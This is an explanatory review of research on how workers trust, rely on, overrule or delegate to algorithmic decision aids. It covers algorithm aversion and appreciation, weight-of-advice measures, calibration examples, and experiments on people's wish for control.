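# Trust in and resistance to machine decision-makers at work, and their effects on effort and performance

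## Trust, reliance and authority when people work with machines

Software now takes part in many decisions that employees used to make by themselves, such as whom to interview, what price to charge and which loans to grant. Research on trust in machine decision-makers studies what people believe about such software, how far they follow it, and how hard they work once it is in use. The research comes from human factors (a branch of psychology and engineering that developed through the study of pilots and plant operators), management studies, and experimental economics, where participants' pay depends on their choices. These fields use somewhat different terms, so this section defines them first.

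A recruiter with 100 applications to review may see an algorithm's rating beside each résumé on her screen. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports a field experiment on this common situation, in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 résumés, some with an algorithm's recommendation attached.

Four things about this recruiter are easy to confuse. Trust is the degree to which she expects the ratings to turn out well and is willing to let her own results depend on them. Reliance is what she does with the ratings, whatever she feels about them. She may follow, adjust or override a rating, or hand all the applications over to the machine. Decision authority is the right to make the final choice, which her employer gave her. Effort is the demanding part of her own work, such as taking ten minutes to read a cover letter properly or phoning a former employer.

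Trust, reliance and authority don't determine one another. Someone screening job applications may distrust the software's ratings but follow them anyway because it is Friday and she has forty applications left. She may trust the ratings but still overrule one because her manager wants a written reason for every rejection and doesn't accept a score of 41 as a reason. She may also have full authority to overrule the ratings for a year without ever using it.

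### Trust as an expectation, reliance as an action

The distinction between trust and reliance goes back to Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that still supplies the field's most common definition of trust. They define it as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. In their model, which borrows from social psychology, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and that intention leads to reliance only if circumstances allow. Other factors also affect reliance. An operator may be too busy to switch the automation on, may be too sure of her own skill to use it, or may find that setting it up takes more work than it saves.

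So a questionnaire about trust does not reliably predict behaviour. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, review earlier studies and find mixed evidence. Stated trust and behaviour are closely related in some studies, but in others they diverge so much that one team coined the phrase "trust reliance paradox".

Economists tend to start with behaviour. *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch's (2026) survey of experimental economics from 2020 to 2026, uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance itself, when people are vulnerable and have limited control. This definition suits experiments, which record choices, but it can mislead because people also delegate decisions to machines for reasons unrelated to expecting good results. Irlenbusch reports two experiments by Hüholt and Szech, with real donations at stake, in which participants delegated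 moral choices more often to an AI than to another person. He interprets this as a way for participants to shift responsibility onto the AI.

### Who holds the decision

A machine can take part in the recruiter's work in four ways, and they differ in who has the last word.

Software that rates job applicants can play four roles in a recruiter's work. It can advise, in which case nothing happens until she acts. It can decide unless someone overrides it, for example by rejecting every evening all applicants who score below 50, except those she has chosen to keep. It can decide alone, because either she or her employer chose to delegate the task. Or it can evaluate the recruiter herself, for instance by scoring her on how many of the people she hired stay for a year, with her bonus tied to the score.

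A recruiter can ignore a machine's advice and decide for herself, but when the machine's choice is the default, she accepts it by doing nothing, perhaps without realizing it. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

Authority also seems to explain some results that otherwise look contradictory. In *We and It*, Chugunova and Sele (2020) reviewed 118 experiments in fields from aeronautics to marketing, and found that people shunned machines in some and relied on them too heavily in others. Much of this conflict eased when they sorted the experiments by whether the decision belonged to human and machine jointly, to the machine, or to the human, with machines that manage people as a further case. People appear willing to take a machine's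 advice, and even to over-rely on it, as long as they have the final say or feel that they do, but they dislike giving it up altogether. In one of the studies, participants could choose who should make a moral decision in medicine, and the most popular option was a doctor advised by a statistical system, ahead of the doctor alone and the system alone.

Chugunova and Sele offer this as a hypothesis and say that relatively few studies address it directly. The hypothesis also does not imply that human oversight works well. Their review covers automation bias, the tendency to act on a machine's false alarms and to miss whatever it fails to flag. Researchers have found this bias in experienced pilots and air traffic controllers as well as in novices, even though all of them had the right to disagree with the machine.

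### Calibration, with an example

Calibration is how closely people's reliance on a machine matches what its performance warrants in each case. Over-reliance means following the machine when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right.

Lee and See use "calibration" more narrowly, for the match between a person's trust and the machine's capabilities, and add two terms that help explain the words "case by case". *Resolution* is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment, or to the system as a whole. A recruiter might trust the ratings the right amount on average and still be no help, because she treats ratings for accountants and circus performers as equally reliable when they are not.

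Suppose the machine judges 80 of the 100 applications correctly and the recruiter, working alone, judges 70 correctly. Each judgment is a yes or no. How well the two could do together depends on which applications each gets wrong, which these totals don't show. Suppose both are right on 60 applications, only the machine on 20, only the recruiter on 10, and neither on the last 10. They then disagree on the 30 applications that only one of them judges correctly, so following the machine can improve or reduce the recruiter's accuracy only on those 30.

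| What the recruiter does when they disagree | Disagreements in which she follows | Final answers that match the machine's | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows | 0 of 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Always follows | 30 of 30 | 100 | 80 |
| Follows only where the machine is right | 20 of 30 | 90 | 90 |
| Follows in 20 cases picked at random | 20 of 30 | 90 | about 77 |

In the last two rows, both recruiters follow the machine equally often and match it on 90 applications, yet one gets 90 right and the other does worse than if she had followed it blindly. The recruiter who never looks at the rating still agrees with it 70 times in 100. A recruiter can therefore follow or agree with the machine often whether she has excellent judgment or none.

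To get 90 right, she needs some sign by which she can recognize when to overrule the machine. If the 10 applications that only she gets right all come from people who changed careers, and none of the 20 that only the machine gets right do, she can follow the rating except for career changers. Without such a sign, her best policy is to follow the rating every time and get 80 right. The possible gain also depends on how much their correct answers overlap. If the machine had also been right on all 70 of the applications she got right, no rule for choosing between them could have beaten the machine.

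In this example, if she knows only the two totals, always following the machine is the sensible choice, yet a researcher who counts outcomes will record over-reliance in each of the 20 cases that the machine gets wrong. Irlenbusch's definition avoids this problem because it is based on evidence. Over-reliance is following a system despite signs that it is unreliable, and under-reliance is rejecting it despite credible signs that it works. This concept is better but harder to measure, and most experiments count outcomes.

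Real data can resemble the bottom row of the table. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right in 75% of cases. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of their decisions. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and caught an error in only 9.7%.

One group in the experiment saw only the AI's verdict, while another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data, each with an explanation. The second group followed correct advice more often (77.4% versus 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% versus 43.8%). Across all four groups in the study, the difference in overriding wrong advice was too small to distinguish from chance, but it was not an improvement. Final accuracy still rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, because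 following a mostly correct machine more often produces more correct answers. Anyone looking only at accuracy would have concluded that people had learned from the extra information how to judge the advice. Even the best group would have been more accurate if it had accepted all the advice.

### How experiments measure reliance

When the answer is a number, the standard measure is the weight of advice. A participant makes a first estimate *A*, sees a recommendation *R*, and gives a final estimate *B*. Then

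weight of advice = (*B* − *A*) / (*R* − *A*).

If the recruiter first scores an applicant at 60, sees the machine's 80 and settles on 65, her weight of advice is (65 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.25, meaning she moved a quarter of the way to the machine's score. A value of 0 means she kept her first score, 0.5 means she moved halfway, and 1 means she adopted the machine's score. The measure is undefined when the machine's score equals her first one. It is negative if she moves away from the advice and above 1 if she overshoots it.

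The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance people move from their first estimate toward an advisor's. Love and colleagues put the typical average at about 0.3. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people, found that estimates moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. If two estimators make independent, unbiased errors of the same typical size, the best weight is 0.5, so people usually give their own first guess too much weight.

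An average weight can hide how people use advice, though. Someone who ignores the advice seven times in ten and adopts it outright the other three also averages 0.3, but never compromises. The general practitioners in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* had a mean weight of 0.54, close to an even compromise, but disregarded the algorithm completely in 29% of their responses. Not everyone mixes responses in this way. Love and colleagues had 89 people estimate the proportions of blue and orange in enough displays to examine each person separately, and simple averaging best described most of them.

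When the answer is a choice rather than a number, researchers look at what happens after the person and the machine disagree. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines the level of reliance as Pr(*a* = *y*<sub>AI</sub> | *y*<sub>AI</sub> ≠ *y*<sub>H</sub>), the probability that the person's final action *a* is the machine's recommendation, given that this recommendation differs from the person's own. The definition covers only disagreements because, when the two agree, the final action doesn't show whether the person relied on the machine.

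The switching rate does not show whether users were right to switch. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore splits the disagreements by whether the AI was correct. Over-reliance is the share of AI-wrong cases in which the user switches to the AI's answer, and under-reliance is the share of AI-right cases in which the user does not. In the recruiter example, both figures are zero for the selective recruiter, while the random one has 67% over-reliance and 33% under-reliance, although the two switch equally often. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that set out to measure appropriate reliance. In 20 of them, people committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which makes this split possible. This design is somewhat less realistic, because few recruiters write down a verdict before they look at the screen.

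The remaining measures concern authority more than advice. In a delegation experiment, participants decide whether the machine will do the task, often before seeing any of its answers. An override experiment counts how often people replace the machine's decision with their own. A low count is ambiguous because someone who checked every case and agreed produces the same count as someone who never checked. Telling them apart requires a measure of effort, such as time spent or documents opened. Willingness-to-pay experiments measure how a machine's involvement changes the amount people will pay. Friedrichsen and colleagues, in a study that Irlenbusch includes, found that listeners valued AI-generated music as highly as human-made music until they learned where it came from. The amount they would pay then fell sharply, which cannot reflect the music's quality because the music was the same.

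### Aversion, appreciation and principled resistance

People show algorithm aversion when they prefer a human's judgment to that of a machine that is at least as good. The human may be themselves, a colleague or an outside expert. People show algorithm appreciation when they give the same advice more weight if they believe it comes from a machine. Whether this helps them depends on how good the advice is.

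Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, point out that writers also use the term "aversion" more loosely, for cases where nobody knows whether the human or the machine performs better, and even for cases where the human does. Preferring the human looks sensible in that last case, and looks like a plain mistake only when the machine is better.

Irlenbusch concludes that neither algorithm aversion nor algorithm appreciation is a general trait. His survey includes managers who decline to hand hiring decisions to a more efficient algorithm, and participants who are readier to follow poor advice from an algorithm than from a human. He describes the survey as selective, so it cannot show how common each pattern is, but solid cases of both are enough to refute the idea of a single standing attitude. A meta-analysis of more than 160 studies and over 80,000 participants,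 described by MIT Sloan, also suggests that appreciation depends on the situation. It appeared where people considered the AI more capable than a human and the task did not call for personal treatment. Irlenbusch grants that personality and a general readiness to trust affect reliance, but he rejects the idea that people share a leaning for or against machines that holds across tasks.

*Just Because We Can, Doesn't Mean We Should*, a 2024 conference paper by Hannon, Ciriello and Gal, argues that research on algorithm aversion tacitly assumes people should judge a machine only by its usefulness. Some people judge it by their values, so refusing to use it is not always a bias. A recruiter may fully accept that the software picks better and still believe that a person who loses a job opportunity is owed a decision by someone who can answer for it. Hannon, Ciriello and Gal call this principled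 resistance and argue that it can push the technology toward what a society wants from it.

Chugunova and Sele describe an experiment that fits this argument, which is based on ethical analysis, not measurement. Participants chose whether a person or an algorithm would do a calculation task whose earnings went to a third party. They preferred the person and punished others who had picked the algorithm. Neither their trust in the algorithm nor how useful they thought it was explained the preference.

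Principle and error can produce identical behaviour. A recruiter who overrules the machine's ratings because she overestimates her eye for talent may well describe her motive as respect for the applicant. The two cases differ in how she responds to evidence that her way is less accurate. If she learns that it gets 70 applications right where the machine's gets 80, and she changes course, she had been mistaken about the facts. If she keeps to it knowing the figures, she has decided to accept ten more mistakes, and the open question is whether she or the applicants bear the consequences.

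## How people judge whether a machine is reliable

The recruiter in the last section could compare her 70 correct judgments with the machine's 80 because the example supplied both numbers, but on the job she would have neither. She starts with some expectation about this kind of software and sees how well it does on a handful of applicants. She then generalizes to applicants and tasks she hasn't seen it handle, and decides whether to follow its next rating. She can go wrong at every step, and her mistakes can make her trust the machine too much or too little.

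### Before and after the first visible mistake

Psychologists have known for decades that simple statistical formulas usually forecast better than experts. A review of 136 studies of human health and behaviour found that the formulas had an average advantage of 10%. Forecasters often relied on the experts anyway, and most explanations of why rested on anecdote. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, proposed that people lose more confidence in a machine than in a person when both make the same errors. For example, a driver may stop using her satnav after it picks a slow route, yet keep trusting her own judgment after making the same mistake.

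In the first of five studies, 361 people played an admissions officer at a business school. For each real past applicant, they read eight facts, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted how successful that person had been compared with classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts. One group practised on 15 applicants and saw their own forecast, the model's forecast and the actual result each time. A second group saw only their own forecasts and the results, a third saw only the model's forecasts and the results, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose, once, whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for the next ten applicants. They earned a dollar for each of those forecasts that came within five percentiles of the actual result.

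Participants who had seen the model make forecasts had less confidence in it and chose it less often, even if they had watched it forecast better than they did. The other four studies, with 206, 410, 1,036 and 354 participants, gave the same result, and the model was the better forecaster in all five. In two of the four, participants forecast rankings of US states instead of outcomes for students. In another, the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgment can't be the whole explanation.

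Anyone who expected near-perfect forecasts can reasonably lose some confidence after seeing the model miss. Betting money on a forecaster who has just missed by more is harder to defend.

Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported what looks like the opposite in *Algorithm appreciation*. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph. Participants then saw a figure of 163 pounds, which was the average of 415 earlier guesses (the true weight was 164), and guessed again, with a chance of a $10 bonus if they were accurate. Some read that the figure was other people's average estimate, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from other people's estimates. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm. The mean weight of advice, which measures how far people moved from their first guess toward the figure, was 0.30 when the figure was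 attributed to people and 0.45 when it was attributed to an algorithm. Logg and colleagues found the same preference in forecasts of song rankings and of romantic attraction. When they asked active researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers expected algorithm aversion.

The two papers mostly studied people at different stages of experience with an algorithm. Nobody in the weight-guessing experiment had seen the algorithm make a mistake. The closest match in the 2015 studies is the group that skipped the practice, and Logg and colleagues point out that these participants chose the model more often than the human. People can favour an algorithm at first and turn against it after seeing it make a mistake. Logg and colleagues complain, with some justification, that later authors cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, which it never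 claimed to show.

Another difference is that most of the 2015 participants weighed a model against their own judgment, whereas the 2019 participants mostly weighed one adviser against another. People discount nearly all advice, so someone who ignores a model may simply have a high opinion of their own judgment. In a further experiment with 403 participants, people preferred the algorithm less strongly over their own estimate than over someone else's. National security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

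People do not always reject a machine after seeing it make a mistake. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people continued to prefer advice from a computerized "expert system" after they had seen it err.

### When only some mistakes come to light

In the admissions study, participants who practised found out how every practice applicant had turned out. People at work rarely get such complete feedback. A recruiter, for example, finds out how the people she hired perform but hears nothing more about those she turned down, so her own decisions determine which of the machine's judgments she can check.

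*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show how much damage this can do. A doctor supervises a machine and decides, for each patient in turn, whether to order a biopsy. She and the machine each judge whether the patient is ill, but she doesn't know which of them is the better judge. After each biopsy, she compares the result with the machine's opinion and revises her belief about the machine by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. When she sends a patient home without a biopsy, she has no result to compare, so her belief doesn't change.

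For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. The doctor correctly judges 80% of the ill and 80% of the healthy. She knows that the machine is right about either 90% or 70% of each group, but not which. In fact it is right about 90%, and its mistakes are independent of hers. She lets the machine decide whenever she thinks 90% is more likely, and otherwise decides herself.

| Who decides on biopsies | Patients biopsied | Machine right about them | Machine wrong about them | Accuracy the doctor sees |
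|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine | 180 (90 ill, 90 healthy) | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| The doctor | 260 (80 ill, 180 healthy) | 234 | 26 | 90% |

With these figures, each biopsy that shows the machine was right multiplies the odds that it is the 90% machine by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and each one that shows it was wrong multiplies them by 0.1/0.3, or one third. One mistake the doctor sees therefore cancels a little over four successes she sees, and she becomes more confident that it is the 90% machine only if it is right in more than about 81% of the cases she checks.

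While the machine decides, half of the patients it flags turn out to be healthy. It also correctly clears 810 healthy people, but they go home unchecked, so they don't raise the doctor's belief in the machine. Her belief falls until she takes the decision back. She then biopsies the patients she herself suspects are ill, and finds that the machine had cleared 162 of the 180 healthy ones. Its record climbs to 90%, and she soon hands the decision over again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that the doctor's belief never settles when the machine really is better and the illness is rare enough.

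A common illness can have the opposite effect and make a poor machine look reliable. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 patients are ill and the machine is the one that is 70% accurate. It flags 560 ill patients and 60 healthy ones, so a doctor who acts on its flags finds that 90% of them are correct, although she would do better alone. Her belief about the machine does settle in this case, but sometimes on the wrong answer.

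Both traps depend on the doctor ignoring the patients she sent home. If she knew how common the illness was, she could judge the machine by counting the patients it cleared. In the first example, the 90% machine would clear 820 of the 1,000 patients and the 70% machine only 660. The model assumes that she doesn't do this, and it includes no data on how many real supervisors do. The model shows that a supervisor can keep overruling a good machine without having anything against machines. ESMT Berlin, the business school where both authors work, stresses this point in its account of the research.

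### Guessing what a machine will find hard

A machine's accuracy on one task doesn't establish how well it will do on another. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, argue that people fill this gap by assuming, as they do with other people, that a machine that can do hard tasks can also do easy ones.

The rule works well for people. Suppose a strong pupil solves 98% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, while a weak pupil solves 80% and 10%. A teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the pupil fails an easy problem, the teacher should put the chance that the pupil is weak at 91%, compared with only 64% after a failure on a hard problem. If the pupil solves a hard problem, the teacher should put the chance that the pupil is strong at 83%, compared with only 55% after a success on an easy one.

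Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 questions from an international school mathematics test to ChatGPT and to people. ChatGPT got 82% right and the people 67%, but the questions that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT than the rest. The researchers then paid 911 other participants to predict how well ChatGPT would do on the questions. Their predictions averaged 80%, close to its actual score. But they explained only 0.2% of the variation in its performance from question to question, while the predictions of 222 participants who judged a human test-taker explained 39% of the variation in human performance. Participants expected too much of ChatGPT on questions that are easy for people and too little on hard ones. When they saw it succeed or fail on a question, they revised their beliefs much as a teacher would about a student.

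Lee and See call this failing poor resolution, and it is hard to see in an average. Dreyfuss and Raux work out how it would affect a firm that has an easy task and a hard task to assign. If the firm thinks AI is much better than people at one task, it infers that the AI has high ability and expects it to be better at the other too. The firm therefore never settles on using AI for only one task, even when that would be most profitable. It adopts AI too late and then uses it too widely.

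Companies train these systems on human writing, so how difficult people find a task is a sensible first guess at how difficult it will be for a machine when nothing better is available. Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that guessing this way is foolish. Their result concerns one version of ChatGPT on one kind of test, and the link between human and machine difficulty may be closer for other systems or tasks.

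People also carry beliefs from task to task in a cruder way. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people do three tasks with what appeared to be a single AI assistant. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time. Participants whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. The AI's actual score on the earlier task had no further influence once the analysis accounted for their estimate at the end of that task.

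Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset of expectations between tasks as the rational benchmark. This seems too strict, because participants had good reason to think they were dealing with one system, and a system that is bad at grammar might well be bad at planning trips. Temperament may also explain some of the link between tasks. For each extra point on a five-point scale of readiness to trust automation, participants' initial expectations were about 8 points higher.

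Within a task, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. This can be consistent with the 2015 finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that a short run of forecasts turns people against a model. They compared reactions to a machine with reactions to a human, and confidence in the machine can fall faster than confidence in the human but still more slowly than the evidence warrants. Their participants also made a single all-or-nothing choice, so a small loss of confidence could reverse the choice of someone who thought the model only slightly better than herself.

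### From belief to the next choice

Beliefs about accuracy do feed into behaviour. The participants of Biswas and colleagues delegated more when they thought the AI more accurate and, for any given belief about the AI, less when they felt sure of themselves. (People also keep decisions for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as a wish for control.)

People may judge an AI differently in general than on a specific case. Spitzer and Holstein (2026), in *Believing vs. Achieving*, asked 240 people to judge whether Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, given their age, education, occupation and working hours. Participants first rated their own ability and the AI's in general. Then, for each of 12 cases, they rated both again and chose whether to delegate the case to the AI, without seeing its answer or any results. In the group that received no extra information, people rated the AI about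 10 points higher on individual cases than in general, while their ratings of themselves barely changed.

Spitzer and Holstein call this "AI optimism". The name is a little misleading, because participants hardly overrated the AI. Their average case-by-case ratings ranged from 68% to 75% across the four groups, and the AI had been right 77% of the time in testing. The general and case-by-case questions also used different scales, which alone could produce a gap. A more worrying finding is that participants tended to keep the cases for which they felt more capable than usual, and those decisions were more likely to turn out badly.

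In both of these experiments, people delegated before they saw an answer, so they could rely only on their beliefs about the AI. Seeing an answer gives people more evidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed the same people deciding whether to delegate and whether to adopt an answer they had seen. Twenty-three expert players teamed up with 16 AI agents in 24 matches of a question-answering game, and made 387 decisions about delegating and 1,440 about adopting a suggestion. The players missed 3.7% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion, and wrong suggestions misled them in 1.5% of cases. Both rates are low, perhaps because experts can check an answer against what they know.

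When player and AI disagreed, however, the AI's reported confidence was little better than chance at indicating whether its answer was right, which is the only time a player needs that guidance. When an AI suggestion matched a wrong answer the player already had in mind, the rate of under-reliance, or failing to take a correct suggestion, rose to 60.7%. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already thinks.

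### Whether feedback and explanations help

Showing people a machine's results is an obvious way to try to correct their misjudgments of it. *The Confidence Equation*, by Kyootai Lee and three colleagues in the Journal of Management Studies, describes six studies of corporate credit rating. Over 30 rounds, participants estimated a rating, saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. They also saw how accurate they and the AI had been. Their first guesses moved closer to the AI's, they relied on it more, and their accuracy rose. But they never deferred to it completely, and most final answers stayed closer to the participant's first estimate than the AI's record justified. Seeing the company's rating from the previous year made people follow the AI more only when that rating was close to the AI's estimate.

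This is good evidence that feedback can reduce under-reliance on a machine. It is weaker evidence that feedback improves calibration, because participants could improve just by trusting the AI more, without learning which of its estimates to doubt.

Spitzer and Holstein tested something closer to that second skill. Some participants could look up how the AI's accuracy varied with age, education and the other facts. Among those given only this information, the gap between general and case-by-case ratings shrank to 3 points, a difference that could be due to chance. A group that also received charts of the underlying income data still showed a gap of 8.5 points. The accuracy information led people to rely more on their case-by-case ratings when deciding whether to delegate, but it had no detectable effect on how well those ratings translated into correct results.

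Feedback can also do harm. In the 2015 study, fifteen rounds of complete and accurate feedback turned people against the better forecaster. The doctor in the biopsy example gets feedback after every biopsy, but it misleads her because it leaves out the patients the machine clears. A hospital could fill that gap by testing a random sample of them. Since almost none of them would need a biopsy, the hospital would have to use a cheaper test or a follow-up call some months later.

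Explanations are the other usual remedy. They are meant to help users tell good answers from bad ones by showing the reasons behind them. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether used cars were worth more than $15,000. Each participant judged 12 cars, and could change each answer after seeing the AI's. The researchers had altered the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time, and they gave participants no feedback on their own accuracy or the AI's. About half of the participants also saw which features of the car had counted towards the AI's answer.

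On average, participants switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one 0.6 times, so they would have done better to ignore it. Those who found the AI more transparent followed more of its advice, both correct and wrong. Matschak and colleagues linked the increase in following wrong advice to two attitudes. People who felt they understood the AI thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more switches to wrong answers. Among people with similar attitudes, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer such switches, which is the benefit designers hope for, but the effects of the two attitudes outweighed it.

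Only the explanations were randomly assigned, though, so the links between transparency, trust and behaviour are correlations. People who like an AI may both call it transparent and follow it. The simple correlation between seeing explanations and switching to wrong answers was 0.105, which could easily arise by chance among 200 people. For switching to correct answers, it was 0.039. The experiment therefore gives little sign that explanations helped, and only a hint that they did harm. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, explanations also did not make people better at rejecting bad advice. One likely reason is that this kind of explanation lists the factors that led the AI to its answer, whether the answer is right or wrong.

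### When the machine keeps changing

The machines in these experiments did not change, at least during a task. The reliability of commercial AI is harder to judge, because the models differ in ways that are difficult to see and companies replace them often.

One such difference is what a model does when it lacks the information to answer a question. It may reply that it can't answer, or it may produce a guess that reads just like a correct answer. How often it guesses affects how far people can rely on its confident answers.

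Suppose two models each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly. The first gives wrong answers to 12 of the other 20 and declines the rest, so 12 of its 92 answers are wrong, or about one in eight. The second gives only one wrong answer and declines the rest, so one of its 81 answers is wrong. Someone who learned from the second model to take answers at face value would accept many more wrong answers if her employer switched to the first, and the screen she types into might look exactly the same.

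A single model can also be less consistent than it appears. Dreyfuss and Raux note that AI systems, unlike calculators, often perform with some randomness, and Biswas and colleagues scripted their assistant's answers partly because the accuracy of real systems fluctuates and depends on context. One correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than a user thinks. If she has also watched the model solve something difficult and applies the teacher's rule, she will conclude that easy questions need the least checking.

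## Why people keep control from machines they know are better

Suppose the recruiter knows that the software rates 80 out of every 100 applications correctly and that she rates 70 correctly, but she cannot tell which of its ratings are wrong. She would do best to follow it every time, yet she may still keep the decision for herself.

Researchers often record this as algorithm aversion, and employers tend to respond by trying to build trust. But she may have other reasons, which more trust in the software would do little to address. She may like deciding, or think the figure of 70 describes other recruiters. She may also expect to take the blame if the software makes a mistake, or worry that following it will make her look lazy.

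### Deciding for oneself

*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments with money at stake, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Participants stated how willing they were to delegate to an AI and, separately, to another human. They delegated too little to both, even when they knew that both performed better than they did. They were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human, which suggests that distrust of machines does not explain why they kept control.

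This is good evidence that distrust of machines was not the main obstacle. It is weaker evidence for Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's interpretation that people value deciding for its own sake. Someone who overrates her own judgment would also turn down both agents, because she can know that an agent is better on average and still think she is an exception.

A series of forecasting experiments tested the wish for control more directly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict the percentile ranks of 20 high school students on a mathematics test. Participants could use their own forecasts or a statistical model's, and knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when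 they could overrule any 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did.

In a second experiment, with 816 people, the size of the permitted change hardly mattered. It should have mattered a great deal if people wanted to make changes because they expected to catch the model's mistakes.

| Largest change allowed (percentiles) | Share who chose the model | Average change they made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | none |
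| 2 | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 | 71% | 5.0 |

Participants who could move each forecast by only 2 percentiles could reduce their average error by at most 2 percentiles. The bonus in this experiment started at 50 cents and fell by 10 cents for every 5 percentiles of average error, so the right to adjust forecasts was worth at most 10 cents. It still raised the share of participants who chose the model by 21 percentage points, and those who had it didn't use the full 2 percentiles. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome but care little about how much. They didn't test a limit below 2 percentiles, so the experiment doesn't show whether a purely symbolic change would have worked as well.

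People also want to keep control when the alternative to their own judgment is another person. In a further experiment, participants chose between their own forecasts and those of either an algorithm or an earlier participant, both with the same stated error. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose the person from 21% to 41%. As in the experiments by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, people were more willing to defer to a machine than to a person.

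Some people will give up money to keep control. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares several roles for an AI in multi-party negotiations. Participants preferred an AI that advised them to one that negotiated for them, although the second earned them more. One explained, "I still have full control." The paper calls this a control premium, but that interpretation was formed after the results were known, and other participants said they refused the AI simply because they distrusted AI.

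Trust also matters. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 American adults, found that people who trusted an AI agent more also wanted it to do more. But many respondents described, in their own words, having the AI do most of the work while they keep the final say. Respondents who feared that automating an activity would make it less fulfilling wanted less automation, which is a sensible objection even if the machine never makes a mistake.

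### Overrating one's own judgment

People can believe everything they are told about a machine and still keep a decision for themselves because they overestimate their own ability. Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022) studied this in *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, where 754 online participants, not professional recruiters, played the role of managers. Each participant saw how 20 workers had done on two short tests and a job task, and then made 20 hiring decisions. For each decision, they saw the test scores and gender of two other workers and picked the worker they thought had done better on the job task. One decision, drawn at random, earned them £2 if it was correct. They then guessed how many decisions they had got right and chose whether to let an algorithm's decisions count instead of their own.

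The algorithm picked the better worker 66.9% of the time and the managers 55.9%, not much better than chance. Only 34.1% of managers delegated the decisions to the algorithm. In a second group, managers first learned how many of their 20 decisions had been correct and whether they had overestimated themselves, and 49.8% delegated. The increase came from managers who stood to gain from delegating. A third group saw the algorithm's formula instead, which did not increase delegation (32.2%).

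Overconfidence seems too small to explain most of the reluctance to adopt algorithms. Dargnies and colleagues do conclude that it is a substantial barrier, and the feedback certainly changed behaviour. But on average, managers thought they had made 11.5 correct decisions when they had made 11.2. The men overestimated themselves by 0.7 of a decision and the women not at all. The algorithm would have made about 13.4 correct decisions, so a typical manager who judged herself accurately should still have delegated.

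The paper's statistical analysis is consistent with this. Without feedback, managers were about 2 percentage points less likely to delegate for each additional decision by which they overestimated their own score. But feedback also raised delegation by roughly 13 percentage points among managers who had guessed their score exactly. They may have been unsure of their guess, or seeing a score such as 11 out of 20 on a screen may have felt worse than guessing it.

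The managers may also have underestimated the algorithm, since they knew how the researchers had trained it but not how often it was right. Half of them kept the decision for themselves even after seeing their own score, so wanting control may have been one reason.

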